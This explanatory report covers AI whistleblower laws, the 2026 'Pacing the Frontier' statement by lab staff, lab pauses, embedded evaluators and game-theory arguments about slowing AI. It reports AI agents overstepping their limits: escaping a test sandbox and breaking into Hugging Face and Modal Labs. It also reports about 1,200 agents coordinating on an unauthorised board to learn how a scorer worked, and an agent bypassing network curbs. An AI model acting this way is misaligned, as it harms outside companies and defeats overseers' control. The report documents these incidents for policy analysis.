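| SEC whistleblower rules | People who report to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company with power to act | In force since January 2026 |
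| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Congress, federal authorities or the employer | Pending |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | In force |

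SB 53 is the first American state law in this list written for frontier AI companies. It bars them from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Google DeepMind and Meta therefore need one for at least some of their Californian staff, even if they don't publish the details. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy left out several of the law's duties, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to directors.

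The law's weakness is its narrow eligibility, which *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributed to late amendments. A software engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job may not be covered. OpenAI lets all its staff use its anonymous line for these reports, which AIWI took as a sign that the company interprets the law generously.

The law also leaves a gap because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI engineer could have warned California's attorney general in June 2026 that models could break out of their test environment, as they did the next month. But nobody died when the models attacked Hugging Face, an AI-hosting company, so the engineer would have had to argue that a later escape could be far worse. The engineer could also have tried to show that OpenAI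 wasn't following its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs.

The federal bill would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties (U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). It would protect someone who reasonably believed that a company wasn't dealing with a serious danger, even if the company was breaking no law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. They would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

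Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly in the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and it was still pending in November. He and the Democrat Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three of its original six sponsors are Democrats, so it has a fair chance of being reintroduced.

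The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's, with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed it without the whistleblower bill or an equivalent, some employees could lose the protection they have under California law.

European law comes closest to the signers' request about going public. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee can lawfully tell the press about a breach if they have reported it and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if going to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports about the EU's AI Act in November 2025, and the directive has applied to breaches of that act since August 2026. But the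 directive still doesn't cover lawful risks that the act doesn't regulate, and it is doubtful how much these protections help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

### Did the letter cause any of this?

Press reports explain most of what OpenAI did better than the letter does. OpenAI says it opened its anonymous hotline in April 2024 (OpenAI (2026)), before the Vox reports and the letter. It released former staff within a week of Vox's first report.

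One concession came after the letter and matches its wording. On 20 June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former employees sell shares on the same terms as current ones. OpenAI had previously set a lower limit for former employees. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only at events the company organises, so excluding someone can hurt them almost as much as cancelling their equity. The signers had asked companies not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit", which would cover such an exclusion. But CNBC had reported employees' complaints about the sales nine days earlier, and that coverage may have been enough to prompt the change.

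Anthropic's change has a similar timing problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to equity. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, three days before the letter, and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. He was replying to public accusations about the agreements, so the letter may not have prompted his statement either.

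Campaigners at AIWI link OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblower policy in October 2024 to the revelations about its exit contracts. Senators had also written to Altman that summer to ask about the contracts. A longer version of the policy came out in 2026, 11 days after SB 53 took effect, and refers staff to that law. Drew noted in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that Anthropic had already taken similar steps.

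The clearest evidence against a large effect is that the companies acted differently. The letter addressed all advanced AI companies, and two signers came from Google DeepMind, yet Google DeepMind hasn't published a policy. OpenAI, which had been through a scandal over its contracts, did the most. If the letter had been the main cause, Google DeepMind should have acted too.

The letter may have mattered more in Washington. Vox had already exposed the contracts, but the signers added the argument that even employees who are free to speak need protection when they warn about dangers that break no law. Saunders argued for better whistleblower protection before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Eight months later, the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, co-sponsored Grassley's bill, which would protect the kind of warning that the signers said the law neglected.

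Lawmakers could have reached the same idea without the letter. Federal law has long used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to protect government employees who report public hazards. California's SB 1047, introduced four months before the letter and vetoed by the governor in 2024, also contained whistleblower protections. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, justifies his bill by citing companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, the practice that Vox had exposed at OpenAI.

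## What has followed the 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement?

The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. By December 2026, the government had agreed on an AI hotline with China and collected voluntary promises from six companies. It had not publicly started work on such tools, and President Trump opposed binding rules. The labs did more than the signers had asked. OpenAI interrupted some of its training, Anthropic postponed its next model, and both gave outside evaluators access. But a week before the statement, OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Those break-ins explain most of the labs' later caution at least as well as the statement does.

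### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* is about 150 words long. Its signers report that the leading companies believe they could soon automate AI research, and they warn that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to pace all of them together. The statement ends with a single request, that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for doing so.

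The signers did not call for a slowdown now. Many of them wanted safeguards in place without wanting to stop AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Signatories disagreed about whether to slow or stop AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite international ban on AI development might become urgent. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. All three could sign because they agreed that the option to do so should exist.

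The signers didn't say what the tools would be. Tim Fist, a policy researcher quoted by Zvi, suggested starting with the government's ability to monitor the labs and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. Zvi agreed but warned against doing only that, because diplomacy takes time and has to start early.

The signers also presented their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had restricted several new models while publishing few rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Zvi read the phrase as an attempt to persuade the White House that the request continued its own policy.

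### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. The two models tested, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, found an unknown weakness in their closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and told the authorities days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Axios named Modal Labs as a second victim.

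OpenAI first said that the models had tried to steal the test answers. METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

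OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the statement came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures. The organisers had probably started before the disclosure, because it would have been hard to agree on a text with people at several companies and collect that many names within a week. The news may still have persuaded some people to sign.

The main idea was also older. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. It was already arguing in its research that the world lacked the tools to pace automated AI development.

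### Who wrote it and who signed

The statement appeared in employees' names, but their employers were also involved. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the text on the first day. The next day, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. OpenAI's management therefore endorsed the statement willingly, not as a concession to staff.

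OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. The 2023 pause letter had quoted a similar line from the company to support its call for a pause.

The list grew to 1,224 signatures by the next day. A copy from the evening of 28 July, when it had 1,134, shows 867 people by name and 267 anonymous signatories listed only by employer (*Pacing the Frontier*). Outsiders can't check the anonymous signatures and have to trust the organisers. The organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that they had thought his nickname was cooler.

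Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the statement's website for each employer's name, counted the results, and divided that count by the number of employees LinkedIn listed for the company that day.

| Employer | Signers in the copied list | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
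| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Others | 18 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn relies on what people write about themselves, and a text search can count a company's name twice if it also appears in a comment. The share of Google DeepMind's staff who signed is probably lower than 1.9%. Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people, so that number must refer to Google DeepMind, but the signers include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company.

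Anthropic still stands out because it had the smallest workforce of the three but supplied almost half the signatures. Its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so its employees could be confident that management approved. The signers also included people who weren't researchers, among them a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed.

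Two of the signers, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, had also signed the earlier right-to-warn letter. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, was a more surprising signer because he had criticized the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. He signed in July because he thought somebody needed to plan for a slowdown, whether or not the world ever used the plan.

xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which is now part of SpaceX, was absent from the statement. Zvi called it the only lab conspicuously missing. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, which asked for much more.

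### The objections

Labs whose researchers fear what they are building do not publicly offer to stop together. The usual reason given for not stopping is that no lab can risk stopping first, and that only a neutral body could check that the others had stopped too, but this explains only why no lab stops alone. John Schulman, one of the signers, said he wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

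The best argument for going to Washington first is that regulators may treat an agreement between competitors to delay their products as a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law when he signed, and the risk is serious enough to have prompted a guide, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). But the law doesn't stop a lab from delaying its own model or letting in inspectors, and both have happened since the statement.

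American labs and officials also worry that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. The statement's defenders answer that this is why the signers asked for an international effort. One reply in Zvi's post was that a US-China agreement would be enough to begin with. Soon after the statement, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested starting with domestic rules instead. It argued that these would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit.

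That argument depends on how much China gains from American work. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models' weights. If it is, faster progress at American labs also speeds up China, so racing is a poor way for the United States to stay ahead. If Chinese labs mostly rely on their own research, the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down.

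Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, complained that the statement was too soft. He objected to its opening, where the signers say that AI could bring a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that only needed a little extra care. He also thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, because a reader could take it to mean models that hack other companies while a signer could mean the replacement of humanity.

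Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it. Soares wanted the signers to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Zvi preferred Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

He was probably right, but the signers' compromise left "pacing" undefined, so officials and companies could later use the word for almost anything.

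A reader of Zvi's newsletter made a more practical objection. The reader wrote that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government that didn't want international bodies deciding anything about an important military technology.

### From an option to a slowdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
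|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises embedded evaluators, and Altman follows |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI hotline and dialogue with China |
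| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord |
| October | Anthropic agrees to let METR assess its models and safety practices |
| November | OpenAI proposes a way to measure pace |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes limits on self-improvement and announces a 14-day wait at Anthropic |

OpenAI's summer pause is the easiest of these to explain. By the end of July, Altman was saying that the break-in had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the details on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being scored on its attempts at tasks, to train models for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez attributes that delay to OpenAI finding that the new Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI had strong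 reasons of its own to pause, and none of the accounts mentions the statement.

In late September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training and most other work with tools on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that it did so because an agent in a training run had bypassed network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot.

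Anthropic's change of position is more closely connected to the statement. Amodei had signed it in July, asking for the option to slow down. In September he wrote that the companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. This was a reversal, since he had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable in an earlier essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons:

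- AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.
- The Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

In his essay, Amodei links to the statement from the words "pacing the frontier", his name for the goal. He credits the break-in and faster progress with changing his mind, while the statement gave him a phrase that more than a thousand people had already accepted. The phrase may have made it easier for rivals to agree with him in public. Anthropic also faced other pressure that week. Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that the company had recently disclosed another case of its models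 hacking outside systems, and that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, had just resigned with a warning about AI.

Amodei still rejected a pause. He wrote that one would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

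This is a reasonable account of why time is worth more now. It is less convincing as a criticism of the pause letter, which proposed spending the six months on shared safety rules and outside checks, the kind of work Amodei now wants.

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, and Musk called Amodei "right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about the danger the July signers described, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

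### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would itself admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with the kind of access employees have. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

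The evaluators matter because a company's promise to train more slowly gives its rivals little reassurance if nobody can see what it is training. Embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab does what it claims, in Amodei's words, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also report incidents and examine how a lab trains its models, as well as the finished models.

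Altman promised that OpenAI would "do the same" and share more soon (Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*, 2026). The headline of Nolan (2026) described Anthropic's offer as permanent access (*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

By the end of November, the two labs had partly kept their promise. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei says evaluators have begun work. But Zvi wrote that both labs have let evaluators in without the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and doing it properly is expensive.

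The difficulty was predictable because an employee who leaks a training method can lose their job, shares and career, while an evaluator may visit several competing labs. The labs could partly solve this with contracts and restricted rooms, but every restriction also limits what an evaluator can find.

Critics have also questioned the evaluators' independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also traced some of METR's funding to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

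A consultancy that earns $200 million a year from a lab has an obvious reason not to upset it. METR's link is weaker. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports in October, though it agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic's policy proposals from June already included a requirement that large developers hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Neither the statement nor the break-in, then, is likely to have given Anthropic the idea of outside evaluation. In September it went further, agreeing to accept evaluators before any law required it and to let them see its daily work. The break-in is more likely than the statement to have prompted this, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that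 its own agents were responsible.

### Washington and Beijing

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

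The accord brought in xAI, which the July statement had not. But the signers had wanted the government to help build tools for slowing the whole field, while the accord deals with how each company supervises itself. Its content is closer to Amodei's evaluators. By then the companies had also suffered a summer of embarrassing break-ins. The statement may have helped put AI on the president's agenda, but Altman had been talking to his officials about pacing before reporters asked him about it in July.

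The agreement with China looks more like what the signers wanted, since it involves the US government and another country. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the reporting channel.

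An incident hotline is better suited to events like the Hugging Face break-in than to the concerns in the statement. If American agents attacked a Chinese company by accident, officials would need to explain quickly that it wasn't an act of war. But a hotline doesn't help either country check how fast the other is training new models. The dialogue could eventually address that, but the two governments have announced no joint work on tools for checking.

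In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. November's elections improved the chances of some kind of AI law, since Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would usually need in the Senate. But overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which he considers very hard at today's level of concern.

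He expects Congress to start with measures that already have bipartisan support, such as protecting model weights from theft and requiring companies to report incidents. Both would help with pacing, because a lab gains little from restraint if a rival can steal its best model, and a government can't verify a slowdown if it doesn't know what the labs are doing.

### Limits on self-improvement

In late September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on how soon AI might automate its own development. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper supports the July signers' premise and adds a date, but the statement may not have prompted it, since Anthropic had already published its own research on the subject before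 the statement.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on the premise. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, submit to independent testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block models that failed. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gave the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.

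Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait is presumably shorter because the company will accept only so much delay while its rivals accept none. The rule applies only to the new model, so Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous one in the meantime.

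Postponing its next model was a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the delay.

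That makes the postponement the best candidate for an effect of the pacing movement rather than an emergency response. But it isn't evidence that the July statement in particular had an effect. Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one reason. Anthropic had also disclosed several break-ins by its own models, so it had plenty of reasons to check its security even if nothing new had gone wrong.

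Critics thought the November proposals were too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that progress could still speed up dramatically under them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a particular model will be dangerous, so companies could continue much as before with official approval. Rodriguez says that thresholds usually take effect when a model is already close to dangerous, and by then somebody could steal it.

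Others doubted that Anthropic would support such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals, but said the only federal bill the company had promoted was an October draft that would override some state AI laws and make it hard for the government to block dangerous models. In November Amodei wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than any federal law, and promised to make passing his five elements a top priority. Congress could test that promise by writing a bill that contains them, as Bullock suggested.

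### How to measure pace

Nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI research without measuring that pace, and the labs' releases are a poor measure of it. In November alone, OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and reviewers were praising Google's new Gemini Neon. But a company can release many models while its research slows down, or none while its research speeds up.

That month OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time. It asked other labs to do the same and proposed using the figures to measure pace, according to Zvi. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If every lab reported perplexity, outsiders could compare how quickly the labs' models were improving,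 and an agreement could cap the improvement allowed in a year.

A cap on perplexity would work only if the labs tested their models on the same text, since a model scores better on simple text than on difficult text. The cap also wouldn't affect reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August, which labs now use after pretraining to improve their models greatly. A lab could keep to the limit and put its computing power into the later stages.

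METR's November findings are closer to what worried the signers. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. If that multiple kept rising, AI would be doing more of the work of building its successors. But the multiple depends on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

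Governments could also limit computing power, which is easier to measure. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works only until engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A ceiling would therefore have to fall as methods improved, or it would allow faster progress than its designers intended.

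Any of these limits also needs someone to check that labs report truthfully. Zvi's July post cites MIRI work showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the lab reports enough information about how it ran them. An inspector could then rerun a sample and see whether the results matched. That would be one of the technical tools the signers had in mind, but the inspector would need the model itself or something very close to it, and labs have been reluctant to give their embedded evaluators that sort of access.

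## What does signing cost the people who sign?

Most signers have sacrificed almost nothing. The texts with the most signatures from frontier labs did not commit anyone to a particular action, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* the day their staff published it. A few people have sacrificed much more by criticising their employer under their own names or by leaving before their shares vested. Rival labs and governments have reason to care about this difference, because people can sign a statement they do not mean if they lose nothing by signing.

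### Four kinds of cost

The four kinds of costly signal that CSET applied to AI in its 2023 report, *Decoding Intentions*, come from research on how governments convince each other that they mean a threat. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts them by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does next. Sunk and reducible costs fall on the sender at once, while installment costs and the costs of tied hands come later. Keeping the promise lowers only reducible costs and the costs of tied hands. Quek's everyday example of a reducible cost is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed, which is a nuisance but saves time if the person leaves.

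CSET's main example of a costly signal from an AI lab was an installment cost, meaning one borne over time. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To avoid adding to a race, it held Claude back until a competitor had released something similar, giving up the revenue it could have earned in the meantime.

Quek also tested how large a cost has to be before it makes a threat more believable. He asked 1,707 American adults to read about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Some read that the threat had cost the country nothing, others that it had cost 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than no cost, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible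 costs made a difference at both levels.

The participants were online volunteers judging an invented war, so the numbers don't carry over to AI labs. But a signature is near the bottom of any such scale, and the experiment suggests readers are right not to give it much more weight than an ordinary remark.

| Text | Costly signal | Who would pay, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter, 2015 | None | Nobody |
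| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Tied hands, weakly | Lab leaders, if they openly broke a principle |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | Nobody |
| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | Installment costs | Named signers, through their careers |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Tied hands, weakly | Lab leaders, if they later opposed the tools they had requested |

Anyone who signed the extinction statement would look foolish if they later dismissed the danger as science fiction. That limits what signers can say, but they can still build whatever they like.

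The Asilomar signatures constrained a few signatories, but only loosely. When Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in 2025, Demis Hassabis took some criticism for defending the change, but he still runs Google DeepMind. Anthropic had a similar experience in February 2026, when it abandoned its best-known unilateral commitment. According to The Next Web, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so any cost of the broken promise with investors is hard to see.

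The right-to-warn letter is different because its named signers had no prospect of making up for what they lost by signing. A researcher who publicly accuses AI companies of silencing staff may find it harder to get hired by one, whether or not the accusation is fair. The best-known sacrifice connected with the letter came before it, when Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. That gave people a reason to listen to him when the letter came out.

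None of the five texts involves a reducible cost, although Quek's results suggest it would be the cheapest way to be believed. For example, each lab could deposit $1 billion with an independent body and get it back after keeping to an agreed limit on training. A lab that intended to keep to the limit would lose only the use of the money for a while. None of the letters proposes such a deposit.

### Two labs deciding whether to slow down

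Whether a free statement can still do some good depends on what the labs stand to gain from ignoring it. Suppose two labs must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. Each lab scores as follows:

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| The lab races | 3 | 2 |

Two rival labs do best if both slow down, because they avoid the danger and neither falls behind. A lab that slows down alone gets the worst result, because it loses its customers and its rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

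Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. A lab that slows scores 4 if the rival also slows and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 4*p*. A lab that races scores 3 if the rival slows and 2 otherwise, so its expected score is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

Here a statement can change the outcome by changing what each lab expects of the other, without any penalty or contract. If each lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will slow down, slowing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race. If their chief executives then sign a joint statement and each lab's estimate rises to 80%, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both slow down.

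If racing alone scores 5 instead of 3, a lab that races can expect 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that its rival slows. That is more than the 4*p* it can expect from slowing, even when it is certain that its rival will slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no statement helps there. The confidence a lab needs in its rival before slowing rises with the score for racing alone. At 3.5 points it needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will slow, and at 4 points even certainty gives it no reason to slow.

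A penalty can make slowing the better choice in the second case. If both labs accept a contract that takes 1.5 points from any lab that races, racing alone is worth 3.5 points instead of 5, and racing together is worth 0.5 instead of 2. Slowing is then better as long as the rival is more likely than not to slow. A penalty of 1 point or less wouldn't be enough.

Extra competitors make a purely verbal agreement harder. Suppose a lab has four rivals and benefits from slowing only if all four slow. If it is 90% sure of each one and they decide independently, the chance that all four slow is about 66%, just under the two-thirds needed in the first version of the example. A text that all of them sign may make them more likely to act together, which is one argument for a joint letter over separate promises.

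Nobody knows which set of numbers describes the real labs. Someone who thinks racing could kill everyone should score it low, so rivals might have learned something useful from the extinction statement about how its signers saw the stakes. But fear doesn't necessarily make a lab want to slow down. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that staff there understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they didn't expect any rival to be as responsible. Researchers who think that way may fear AI and still consider winning the race alone the best result available.

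### Would a lab that meant to race sign anyway?

Even in the first version, where a statement works if the rival believes it, the rival may have no good reason to believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection in 1990. A lab that intends to race scores 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races, so it also wants the rival to slow and has the same reason to sign a statement in favour of slowing as a lab that means it.

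Suppose a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to be sincere or to be planning to race. If both kinds of rival would sign, a signature doesn't change the odds. If every sincere rival would sign, the probability that a signer is sincere rises above two in three only if more than half of insincere rivals would refuse. Drawbacks to signing make a signature better evidence of sincerity when they lead insincere rivals to refuse.

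Aumann's own example used slightly different scores. Each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile.

Farrell and Rabin accepted his logic but suspected that people would manage to cooperate anyway. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this by letting one player send the other a message. When players sent the message before choosing their own move, the results supported Farrell and Rabin. After a message promising the cooperative move, people made that move 94% of the time, compared with 35% in games without messages. When senders had already chosen their move and receivers knew it, the messages made no clear difference.

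The second result is more worrying for AI. A company that has bought the chips and scheduled a training run is closer to a player who has already moved. Its statement might still be sincere, but its rivals know it was probably going to train the model anyway.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, got results closer to Aumann's view. Messages helped their players reach the better outcome, but less reliably when each player would benefit from the other's cooperation regardless of their own choice, as each of the two labs would.

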